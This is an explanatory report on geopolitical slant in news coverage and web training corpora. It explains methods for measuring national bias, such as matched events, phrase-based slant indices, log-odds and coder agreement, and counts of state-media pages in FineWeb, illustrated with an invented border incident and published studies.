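# Geopolitical slant in AI training data and its effect on how models judge states

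## What is geopolitical slant, and where could a model get it?

Geopolitical slant is a systematic lean toward or against a state. It can appear in the events a text covers, the words it uses for them, or whom it holds responsible. Measuring slant requires a standard, and people disagree about which standard is right. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text favours one government's account of events. Whether a model's answers show the same lean is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a model can also pick up slant from several other sources.

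### One incident, two reports

In an invented example, two neighbouring states, Averland and Belmark, both claim the Tarn valley. A Belmark missile destroyed an unarmed Averland reconnaissance plane over the valley and killed its crew of five. Belmark's controllers had warned the crew twice by radio and got no answer. The flight was the ninth of its kind that year. Three weeks earlier, Belmark had moved a missile battery into the valley.

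The *Averland Courier* opens its story this way:

> Belmark's forces shot down an unarmed patrol plane on Tuesday, killing all five crew members. The attack came three weeks after Belmark moved missiles into the disputed Tarn valley. Families waited through the night for news at the crew's home base.

And the *Belmark Herald*:

> An Averland spy plane came down over the Tarn valley on Tuesday after its crew left two radio warnings unanswered. The flight was the ninth of its kind this year. Averland's military confirmed that five personnel were aboard.

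The two papers differ first in what they cover. The Courier leaves out the radio warnings and the eight earlier flights, and the Herald leaves out the missile battery. A paper can also leave out a whole event. If an Averland patrol wounded two Belmark farmers that same week and only the Herald sent a reporter, someone who read only the Courier would never learn of it. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes an older scheme, which D'Alessio and Allen drew from 59 studies of US presidential elections. The scheme separates the choice of stories (gatekeeping) from the amount of space each side gets (coverage) and the opinions that journalists put into the text (statement).

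Tone is the emotional charge that a text attaches to an actor or event. The Courier adds emotion with the word "attack" and its mention of the waiting families, while the Herald removes it by writing "five personnel were aboard." *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) lists tone alongside selection and treats framing separately, as how a story is shaped once an outlet has decided to run it.

Entman's *Framing* (1993), the standard account, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. The Courier presents the problem as an attack caused by Belmark's build-up, which suggests removing the missiles as the remedy. The Herald presents the problem as a series of spy flights, so the obvious remedy is for Averland to stop them. Entman adds that what a frame omits can matter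 as much as what it includes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives a real example from the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which Russian media stress who actually controls a territory, while Ukrainian media stress which country it is internationally recognized as belonging to.

Finally, slant can affect who seems responsible for an event. "Belmark's forces shot down" names who acted, while "came down" does not, so a hurried reader of the Herald might take the event for an accident. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) treats responsibility separately from framing because linguistic research has found that a sentence's grammar affects whom readers hold accountable.

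These four kinds (selection, tone, framing and responsibility) overlap, and other researchers divide the field differently. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) screened more than 3,000 papers on media bias and its detection. It found no agreed definition of media bias, and different authors used different names for much the same thing.

### Slant without falsehood

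Every sentence in both stories is true, and the same can happen in real reporting. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares three accounts of a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003. All three could pass a fact-check. Fox News reported that US forces killed "at least 54" Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times reported that "as many as 54" insurgents were killed and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians.

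Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) turn this into a formal distinction in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a later survey of the theory. An outlet gathers facts and follows a rule for turning them into a report. Under distortion, the outlet could have passed on the facts as they are but reports something else. Under filtering, the report has to be smaller or coarser than the facts, so the outlet must choose what to convey. They count needless withholding as distortion too. An editor at the Courier who knew of the radio warnings, had space for them and cut them would be distorting the news, even though every printed sentence is true.

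The distinction matters for readers because a truthful report is never less informative than a distorted one, but two filtered reports usually can't be ranked this way, since each is more useful for some decisions. An Averland pilot due to fly over the valley tomorrow needs to know about the missile battery, while a diplomat drafting a protest needs to know about the warnings. The distinction also matters for training data, because removing false statements from a collection of text would leave both newspapers' reports in it, along with their slant.

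Slant can also arise without anyone intending it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news market, an outlet that wants only a reputation for accuracy still shades its reports toward what its readers already believe, because readers reasonably take a surprising report as a sign of a poor source. The effect should be worst where readers cannot check the outcome soon, as in coverage of a foreign war, one of their examples. If that is right, we should expect national slant in conflict reporting even from a free press, and state control adds to it.

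### Measured against what?

Researchers on language models use three reference points. They can give different verdicts on the same answer.

The simplest standard to apply is equal treatment. A role swap tests this by exchanging the countries in an otherwise identical scenario and comparing the two answers. Abboud and colleagues use scenarios that differ only in the country names, and their example of a failure is a model that writes "security operation" for one state's conduct and "invasion" for another's. A second standard is agreement with a documented record, such as votes, treaties or incident logs. A third is to compare sources with each other and say only that one leans further toward Averland than another. Gentzkow and colleagues think that bias can generally mean only this kind of relative difference, and that calling an outlet "unbiased" makes sense only in special cases. Vallejo,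 Baldwin and Frermann (2023) argue in *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* that framing shows most clearly when reports of the same event are compared.

Now suppose a joint commission logged eighteen exchanges of fire in the Tarn valley over ten years and found that Belmark's side fired first in fourteen of them. A user tells a chatbot only that there has been shooting again, and asks how likely it is that Belmark started it. The chatbot answers 78 percent. If the user asks about Averland instead, it answers 22 percent.

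Under the equal-treatment standard, the 56-point gap is a clear slant against Belmark. Measured against the commission's log, there is no slant, because fourteen out of eighteen is 78 percent. If the Courier's military correspondent would have put the figure at 95 and the Herald's at 40, comparing the chatbot with them shows only that it is harder on Belmark than one correspondent and easier than the other.

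The first two verdicts use different meanings of bias, which Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. Bias can mean the gap between a model's picture of the world and the real world, or between that picture and an ideal world in which everyone gets the same treatment. Research on gender or race mostly uses the ideal, on the moral ground that people deserve equal treatment whatever group they belong to. Choi and colleagues argue that this ground is much weaker for states, which pursue their own interests and behave differently from one another, so they measure models against states' real conduct, using votes in the UN Security Council. Their argument has force, because a chatbot that summed up those ten years by splitting the blame evenly would treat the two states alike but misdescribe the record in Belmark's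 favour.

Whether a model should consider which state acted depends on the question, though. When the facts are uncertain, a state's history is evidence, and ignoring it makes predictions worse. But if the question gives every relevant fact (an unarmed plane, a missile, two unanswered warnings) and asks whether the shooting was lawful, the country's name should not affect the answer, so swapping the countries' roles is a fair test of slant. Harder cases fall between these two. For example, Belmark's past is relevant to whether its commander meant to provoke a crisis, so a model could defensibly interpret the same act differently for different states.

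Records have a different weakness: somebody decides what goes into them. The commission counted shots, but if it had counted flights over the valley, Averland would look worse. Comparing sources avoids that problem but provides no fixed standard. The midpoint between the papers isn't necessarily correct, and it will move if the Courier becomes more strident next year.

Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and doubt that neutrality is possible at all. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the American political philosopher John Rawls for the view that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply this doubt to language models. They note that a neutral stance in an international conflict often benefits the stronger side, and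 that giving opposing accounts equal space can make a weak claim seem more credible than it is. They still think that neutrality comes in degrees and that some approximations are worth having. A figure for slant therefore means little unless the reader knows the reference point used to measure it.

### How a model is made

Most developers disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training process, which is broadly similar for other models.

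Collecting training data begins with a web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected pages since 2008. Slant can enter here because some publishers opt out. A site can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but studies have found that the major AI crawlers generally obey. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 58 percent of politically neutral ones asked OpenAI's training crawler to stay away, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, report a similar split by reliability: 60 percent of reputable news sites disallowed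 at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

Neither study sorted outlets by the state they favour, so the direction of any geopolitical effect is unknown. But the same mechanism would easily apply to geopolitical slant, because a newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to block crawlers, while a government outlet that wants foreigners to read its version has a reason to admit them. Contracts also affect which crawlers an outlet admits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde, The Times and the Washington Post, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors.

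Developers then filter the pages by removing duplicates and page clutter, sorting by language and scoring for quality. The result is the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learns. For Olmo 3, a pool of more than nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) became a mix of about six trillion. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, developers drop the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and include the top 5 percent seven times. So if the Courier's polished English scored higher than a clumsy translation of the Herald, the corpus could end up with seven copies of the Courier's account and none of the Herald's, even if no developer had considered the Tarn valley. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that quality filters often exclude particular communities and topics, and that minority dialects and languages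 with little text online tend to disappear.

During pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more likely. This procedure does not distinguish facts about the world from the habits of the people who wrote about it. If three quarters of the relevant passages call an aircraft a "patrol plane" and one quarter call it a "spy plane", a model that predicts well will, absent other clues, favour "patrol plane" about three to one.

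A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. It continues text and has no settled way of answering, so its slant depends heavily on the prompt. It will probably continue an opening in the Courier's style like the Courier, and one in the Herald's style like the Herald. Olmo 3 also goes through a shorter training stage on selected material before the base model is finished. That material includes reasoning written by other organisations' models, so a model may pick up habits from another model as well as from the web.

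Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then by rewarding good outputs. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than one percent of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. But these examples teach the model what an answer should look like, including when to hedge and when to refuse. Slant could come from the people who write and rate the answers, from company policy, or from a government with power over the company. Fisher and colleagues observe that bias from such data is often unintended but sometimes deliberate.

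Finally, slant can come from retrieval. Many chatbots search for documents when a user asks a question and base their answers on what they find. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, but its answer about the downed plane may now depend on whether the search returned the Courier or the Herald. A slanted answer is therefore not enough to show that the training corpus is slanted. The pages available for retrieval also differ from those available for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among the million most visited websites, 10.6 percent barred OpenAI's training crawler, while only 6.5 percent barred the crawler that fetches pages for individual users.

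### Who relies on the answers

Chatbots usually give a single account of the news, which makes omissions harder to notice than when comparing two newspapers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent call them their main source. These shares are still small, but a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, the task in which a slant toward one country's media would do the most damage. Many users do not routinely go back to the original sources. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked through.

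Officials are a smaller group, but more is at stake in each answer they get. Choi and colleagues describe growing use of language models for diplomatic analysis, crisis assessment and decision support. Suppose an adviser in a third country asks for a one-page brief on the Tarn valley an hour before a meeting. A brief that begins with the missile battery leads naturally to options for deterring Belmark, while one that begins with nine flights and two warnings leads to calling Averland and asking it to stop. Every line in both briefs could be accurate, and the adviser might not have time to find out what was missing.

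## How do researchers measure national bias in news coverage?

Political scientists were measuring national bias in newspapers decades before anyone trained a language model on them. Since a slanted report can be true throughout, they compared coverage with reports of a similar event, a list of what happened, another source's vocabulary, or the judgments of trained readers. The same methods could be used to measure slant in a training corpus, but each needs information that a collection of web pages may not contain.

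### Matched events

Entman saw that two attacks on airliners came close to an experiment on the American press, because the United States was the accuser in one case and the shooter in the other. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290. Each military said it had mistaken the airliner for a hostile aircraft.

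Robert Entman's 1991 study compared the amount and wording of US coverage of two airliner shootings, the Soviet downing of a Korean plane in 1983 and the American downing of an Iranian one in 1988. *How the US Media Demonizes Iran*, an opinion article in The Nation, gives the main results. In the two weeks after each shooting, the New York Times ran 286 articles on the Korean plane and 102 on the Iranian one, while Time and Newsweek together ran 51 pages on the first and 20 on the second. In the Times and the Washington Post, the most common terms for the Korean case included "barbaric", "deliberate" and "murderous", while those for the Iranian case included "mistaken", "tragic" and "understandable". Entman concluded that the first story was about a nation's guilt and the second about the difficulty of operating complicated weapons.

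No two events match exactly. The Korean airliner shot down by the Soviet Union carried dozens of Americans, including a congressman, and the USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when it shot down the Iranian airliner. An editor with no bias toward either government might still have run more stories about the first disaster and used "mistaken" more freely about the second. Researchers can't tell from two cases how much of the gap in coverage these differences explain.

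Herman's *Civilian Plane Shoot Downs and International (In)justice* adds a third case, Israel's shooting down of a Libyan airliner in February 1973. The Times held then that "no useful purpose is served by an acrimonious debate" over blame, ten years before it called the Soviet attack mass murder. Americans didn't fire on the Libyan plane, so embarrassment about the US Navy can't be the whole explanation. But this is limited evidence, because Herman is a critic of the newspaper and was looking for a contrast when he chose these editorials.

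Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier used such pairs to make a general argument in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). They predicted that American media would treat the victims of enemy states as worthy of attention and sympathy, and the victims of friendly states as unworthy. In their best-known pair, they compared coverage of Jerzy Popiełuszko, a Polish priest whom secret police officers murdered in 1984, with coverage of a hundred priests, nuns and other religious workers who died violently in Latin American countries that the United States supported. The New York Times ran 78 articles on Popiełuszko and 57 on the hundred others combined.

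Critics object that the two sides of the comparison differ in news value, and that Herman and Chomsky chose the pairs themselves. The murder of a priest by the police was unusual in Poland. It came during a confrontation between the government and the Solidarity trade union, and it led to an open trial of the officers, which gave reporters weeks of new material. Killings in Guatemala were no longer surprising, and very few led to a trial. Ordinary news judgment would therefore produce a gap in coverage in the same direction. The rest of the gap can't be measured reliably, because nobody knows how many articles an impartial press would have published about a hundred such deaths.

 

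That leaves the size of the bias unknown, even if its direction seems clear. A fairer test would fix the rule for choosing pairs before counting articles. It could, for example, take every airliner that a military has shot down since 1950, but there are few such cases. Comparing several countries' reports of one event avoids the mismatch, but automated studies rarely do this. Vallejo and colleagues found only one that did among the 63 papers they reviewed.

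### Coverage against a record

Researchers can find what a newspaper left out by comparing its coverage with a list of events. In *Filtering revolution*, Baum and Zhukov (2015) listed 1,510 protests, attacks and other incidents in the Libyan civil war of 2011, with the date, place, participants and casualties of each. They also collected 213,406 articles that mentioned Libya, from 2,252 newspapers in 113 countries. They then estimated how a newspaper's chance of running any Libya story on a given day depended on the previous day's events, allowing for fading interest over time and for what other papers with the same owner had just printed.

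| Change in the previous day's events | Newspapers in non-democracies | Newspapers in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Protests rise from 0 to 3 | 45% less likely to run a Libya story | No clear change |
| Civilian casualties of rebels rise from 0 to 18 | 131% more likely | No clear change |
| Civilian casualties of the government rise from 0 to 130 | No clear change | 8% more likely |

Baum and Zhukov conclude that the press favoured the existing government in non-democracies and its challengers in democracies. The evidence is much stronger for non-democracies. Newspapers in democracies barely reacted to two of the three kinds of event, and their reaction to the third was small. The evidence that they favoured the rebels comes more from country averages. After government killings of civilians, 25 percent of newspapers in democracies ran a Libya story, compared with 15 percent elsewhere. NATO's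 intervention on the rebels' side doesn't seem to explain the difference, since democracies outside the alliance showed much the same pattern.

The design has two weaknesses. It counts any article containing the word "Libya", so a newspaper that printed an item on oil prices that mentioned Libya the day after a massacre would get credit for covering the war. The record also comes from news organisations, including Reuters, the BBC, Al Jazeera, Russia's RIA Novosti and China's Xinhua. Using outlets from several regions offsets the omissions of any one of them, but the record still lacks any atrocity that none of them reported.

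Chen, Bruno and Roth (2023) point out in *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* that measuring selection bias properly requires the full set of stories an outlet could have run, which D'Alessio and Allen called "unknowable and unidentifiable". For most subjects, no such list exists. One way around this is to find a moment when coverage changed but the facts probably didn't.

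Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2017), in *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, found such a moment in the UN Security Council, which has ten temporary seats with two-year terms. A seat makes a friendly government more useful to Washington, and so gives Washington more reason to keep that government's abuses out of the papers. It shouldn't make the country's police any gentler. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott counted articles on human rights abuses in each foreign country in five large American newspapers from 1946 to 2010. They measured alliance by how often a country sided with the United States in General Assembly votes on which Washington and Moscow disagreed. Their model is, in outline:

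ln(expected articles) = β × alliance × membership + controls for country, year and other factors

Alliance runs from 0 to 1, and membership is 1 while the country holds a Council seat and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −3.14. The standard deviation of alliance was 0.215, so the effect of a difference that size is e^(−3.14 × 0.215) − 1, or about −49 percent. This means that if one country votes with the United States 21.5 percentage points more often than another, a Council seat cuts reporting on its abuses by about 49 percent relative to the other's.

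Nearly all of this comes from 1981 to 1992, under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, when the figure was 53 percent. The estimate for the remaining years is close to zero. Reagan's State Department ran an Office of Public Diplomacy that confronted editors, rewarded friendly reporters with briefings and placed opinion articles under false names. The State Department's human rights reports shifted in the same way as newspaper coverage, but Amnesty International's did not, so a real improvement in allies' behaviour is an unlikely explanation.

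Lai (2025), in *Capturing the Fourth Estate*, studied the same five newspapers and reached the opposite conclusion about when they favoured American allies most. Lai counted how often they named each of 1,603 foreign leaders between 1960 and 2015, and compared the counts with human rights scores that combine several monitors' findings. Violations brought leaders more coverage the more their countries' votes differed from those of the United States, and this pattern was stronger after the Cold War. The two results can both be right because Lai counted every mention of a leader, including those in stories about elections or missile tests, while Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott counted only articles about abuse and looked only at how that coverage changed with a Council seat.

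Lai's evidence on the cause is more varied. The bias was smallest at the New York Times, which had the most foreign correspondents, and it appeared only for distant countries, where newspapers depend more on official briefings. If this dependence causes the bias, a government can slant independent newspapers by choosing what to talk about.

### Distinctive wording

Researchers can measure slant in wording without a list of events if they have text whose political leaning is already known. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro used speeches in the US Congress to build a slant index. They chose a thousand phrases that Republicans and Democrats used at different rates, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". They estimated how the use of each phrase varied with the politics of a speaker's constituency, then placed 433 American newspapers on the same scale based on the phrases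 each paper printed.

Nothing ties the method to parties. Suppose Averland's foreign ministry writes "patrol plane" 9 times per 10,000 words and "spy plane" once, while Belmark's writes "patrol plane" once and "spy plane" 7 times. Put Belmark's ministry at 0 on a scale and Averland's at 1. Each phrase then has a rate at zero, *a*, and a slope, *b*: 1 and +8 for "patrol plane", 7 and −6 for "spy plane". If a newspaper in a third country uses the two phrases at rates *f* of 6 and 3, its best-fitting position is:

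Σ b(f − a) / Σ b² = [8 × (6 − 1) + (−6) × (3 − 7)] / (64 + 36) = 0.64

So the newspaper writes somewhat more like Averland's ministry. The index doesn't distinguish between adopting the ministry's phrases and quoting them to dispute them, and it doesn't measure slant expressed in other ways. A newspaper that never covered the Tarn valley would have no meaningful score.

In the American data, readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation between newspapers, and ownership explained little. Ownership seems to matter more for which foreign news a paper carries. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* (Baum and Zhukov, 2018) examined 591,532 articles on US-led military operations in Libya, Iraq, Afghanistan and Kosovo, and found that newspapers with the same owner were similar in what they covered. Papers in the same chain are therefore not independent evidence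 of a country's opinion.

Researchers who have no list of telling phrases can let the texts supply one. For every word, they compare its odds of appearing in outlet A with its odds in outlet B. If a word appears *y* times in *n* words, its odds are y / (n − y). Say that "annexed" appears 40 times in 10,000 words of outlet A and 5 times in 10,000 words of outlet B. The log-odds ratio is:

ln(40 / 9,960) − ln(5 / 9,995) ≈ −5.52 + 7.60 ≈ 2.1

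Zero would mean no preference, and 2.1 means that the odds are about eight times higher in A. The standard error, which measures how much the figure could vary by chance, is roughly √(1/40 + 1/5) ≈ 0.47, and nearly all of it comes from the five uses in B. Dividing 2.1 by 0.47 gives a z-score of about 4.4, far beyond what chance would usually produce. The size of the preference is still uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from about three times the odds to about twenty times.

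Raw ratios are unreliable for rare words. If "Anschluss" appears three times in outlet A and never in outlet B, its raw ratio is infinite, and those three uses put it at the top of the list. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) corrects for this by adding a smoothing prior, a small amount of imaginary text with the same word frequencies as a large background collection. Suppose the prior is 1,000 words long. If "annexed" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in the background, each outlet gets one extra use of it, and its log-odds ratio falls only slightly, to 1.9, with a z-score still at 4.4. If "Anschluss" appears once per 10,000 words, each outlet gets a tenth of a use. Its log-odds ratio becomes 3.4, but its standard error is 3.2, so its z-score is only about 1.1. Ranking words by z-score therefore puts "annexed" well ahead of "Anschluss".

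These standard errors are valid only if each word is an independent draw, and words in news articles aren't independent. All 40 uses of "annexed" might come from two long articles about one treaty. The ratio also can't separate slant from subject matter, since an outlet that covers more territorial disputes will write "annexed" more often whatever its view of them.

Chen and colleagues reduce the second problem by comparing only sentences that name the same two people, institutions or countries. They took 1.8 million English-language articles from 519 sources, all from 2020, and hid the two names in each sentence. They then used a language model to turn the remaining context into a list of numbers, and averaged these lists for each outlet. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets was 1.42 for sentences about Iran and the United States and 1.12 for China and the United States,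 but only 0.08 for Mexico and the United States. A single figure for "American coverage of Iran" would hide that domestic split. The method shows that the two groups of outlets discuss Iran differently, but not which of them is slanted.

### Framing and tone toward a named actor

Word counts miss much that any reader would notice, such as whether a story blames Belmark. The traditional remedy is hand coding, in which researchers write a codebook defining each category and at least two people separately apply it to the same articles. Vallejo and colleagues note that hand-coded datasets typically contain far fewer than 100 articles because the work is slow.

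To check the codebook, researchers measure how often the coders agree. Simple agreement is misleading when one answer is common, so they usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 articles about the downed plane and decide whether each one blames Belmark. Both say yes to 75 and both say no to 10, so they agree on 85 percent. But the first coder said yes 80 times in all and the second 85 times. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which most content analysts would consider too low. Even a high kappa doesn't rule out bias, since two coders who grew up in Averland might agree perfectly and share the same slant.

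Language models now do much of this coding. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung's distinction between war journalism and peace journalism. War journalism concentrates on visible destruction, leaders and the division between "us" and "them", while peace journalism gives more space to trauma, ordinary people and possible solutions. Kaur and Arora collected about 22,000 English-language articles on the war between Israel and Hamas, published from October 2023 to February 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain and the Middle East, but excluded Israeli and Palestinian sources. A language model labeled signs of each kind of journalism in a sample of 9,000 articles and had to supply the passage that justified each label.

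Signs of war journalism were more common in all three regions. Kaur and Arora used a second model to identify the roles in a sentence, such as assailant and victim. American and British outlets named Hamas as the assailant more often than Israel, and Middle Eastern outlets did the reverse.

That reversal has several possible causes. An outlet that wrote mostly about the Hamas attack of 7 October would name Hamas as the assailant, and one that wrote mostly about the bombing of Gaza would name Israel, even if both described every event in the same way. The counts therefore reflect which events an outlet covered as well as whom it blamed. The regional groups are also broad. The Middle Eastern group includes both Syria's state news agency and Cumhuriyet, a Turkish newspaper critical of its own government. Finally, Galtung's scheme treats attributing blame as a sign of war journalism, so an accurate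 report of who fired first can count against a newspaper.

The checks on the models were also limited. Kaur and Arora read the war and peace labels and judged them faithful to the articles, but they reported no kappa. They compared a model's labels with human labels on a separate task, sorting articles into general frames such as health or security. Averaged over the frames, 39 percent of the labels the model assigned matched the human labels, and it found 58 percent of the labels that humans had assigned.

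Tone is easier to automate. The pipeline in *From Entity Mentions to Tone* gives a local language model one news article at a time, and the model returns a sentiment label, a score from −1 to 1 and a list of the people, organisations and places mentioned. A person's tone balance at a given outlet is the share of their mentions in positive articles minus the share in negative ones. If the Courier names Belmark's defence minister in 20 articles, 3 of them positive and 12 negative, the balance is 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45. (The net stance index, used later for training corpora, is calculated with a similar subtraction.) Most news is negative, so the pipeline also compares each outlet's average with that of the whole collection, which was −0.192 for 8,358 Albanian articles from 124 sources.

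The model scores each article as a whole and assigns that score to everyone in it, so an admiring obituary of a murdered diplomat could count as negative coverage of the diplomat. The model also returned a sentiment label for only 52 percent of the articles and found named people in only 8 percent, which leaves fewer than six articles per outlet for comparing how outlets treat individuals.

The researchers had no human labels to check against, so they compared the sentiment labels with those of GDELT, an automated database of world news. The two agreed 59 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be about 0.38 if both systems had used the three labels equally often, and lower if both had favoured the same label.

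A model used to score tone may itself be biased for or against the people named in the text. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* cites experiments by Elbouanani and colleagues, who found that a model's sentiment rating of an otherwise identical sentence changed with the politician named in it. Replacing the names with fictitious ones reduced the effect. Replacing country names should also help, although a mention of the Kremlin would still identify Russia.

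### What a web corpus lacks

All four approaches work best on a newspaper archive where each article has a known publisher and date. Web corpora are messier. Some keep each page's address, but this identifies the website, not necessarily the source. One news agency's report can appear on hundreds of sites, and a forum post can copy half of it without credit. When comparing countries' media, the missing publisher is the most serious gap. Copies are also a problem, because a log-odds calculation that treats 300 reprints as 300 independent articles will greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

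Researchers can still compare matched events by searching the corpus for reports on both airliners. But if it holds few Iranian reports on Flight 655, they can't tell whether Iranian newspapers wrote little about it, blocked the crawler, or had their articles removed by a quality filter. This would prevent a study of editors' choices but not of what a model learns, because the model trains only on the text in the corpus, regardless of why other reports are missing.

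Comparing coverage with outside records works better for training data than comparing publishers, because UN votes and logs of attacks exist outside the corpus. Such records can settle how a state voted, but not how threatening it is. The slant index also transfers fairly well, since the reference texts can come from foreign ministries and the pages under study need no label. The analyst would first have to separate news and politics from the rest of the web, where a word like "annexed" may refer to a building rather than territory.

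Tone scoring needs less input than the other methods, only a page and the name of a state, so it is the easiest to run on billions of pages. But the Albanian results show that a score may mean little until people have checked a sample by hand. The coders for that sample should come from more than one of the countries involved, because otherwise a high kappa could simply mean that they share a point of view.

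## How much of a training corpus can be traced to states and their media?

Researchers can find state media in a training corpus by checking the pages' web addresses against a list of state outlets. By that count, state media supply about 0.2 percent of recent English pages in one open corpus, and about 1 percent of Russian pages and nearly 18 percent of Uyghur pages in its multilingual companion. This method misses state text copied onto other sites. When researchers searched a Chinese corpus for passages that had come from the government, only about an eighth of the matching pages were on known government or news sites.

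### Matching addresses to outlets

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* introduces WorldStateMedia, the dataset that provides the broadest count by web address. Its list of outlets comes from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media that draws on interviews with local experts and journalists. The database sorts outlets into seven categories based on their funding, ownership and editorial control. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) describes the most controlled category as "fully subordinated to state authorities". At the other end are independent public media, such as South Korea's Yonhap news agency. The database's 2025 edition covered 606 outlets in 170 countries. It classified 512 of them as captured or controlled and put 19 in the most independent category, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor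 2025 Published* (2025).

WorldStateMedia merges the seven categories into two, labelling the three most controlled "controlled" and the other four "independent". It therefore counts the BBC and France 24 as independent, and China's Xinhua, Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera as controlled.

The researchers had a language model propose a website address for each station and newspaper, then checked the answers by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses. They looked for pages from those addresses in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl's archives between 2013 and 2025, and in FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to 2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

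That total includes many articles more than once. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on the resulting text performed better. An article that stays online for years can therefore appear in many crawls. The 79 million English pages come from 21 million addresses, an average of nearly four copies each. Counting the repeats is appropriate when studying what a model learns, since the model trains on every copy, but it would overstate how much a government publishes.

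The share of state media varies enormously by language:

| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
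| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The high shares mostly reflect how little other text there is. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so about 30,000 state-media pages make up 17.8 percent of them. State media account for 1 percent of its 699 million Russian pages, or about 7 million pages.

Those pages sometimes come from a state other than the one where the language's speakers live. The corpus has about 40,000 Hausa pages from state media. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria and Niger, but Nigeria's state outlets contributed only 323 non-English pages in total, so nearly all the Hausa pages must come from elsewhere, probably from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC, which has a Hausa service.

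The "controlled" label also groups together outlets from rival states. The dataset applies it to both Xinhua and Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which has long broadcast in Uyghur. The two outlets give very different accounts of how Beijing treats the Uyghurs, so a high share of "controlled" text doesn't show which government's version is most common in the training data.

### Why the controlled share of English pages rose

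In the first English crawl of 2013, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state-media pages. By the middle of 2025, they supplied 93 percent. That looks like a flood of government text, but over the same period state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 percent of all English pages to 0.19 percent. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a different picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
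|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The rise to 93 percent happened mainly because the independent outlets' share of the corpus fell by about 95 percent, while the controlled outlets' share grew by about a quarter.

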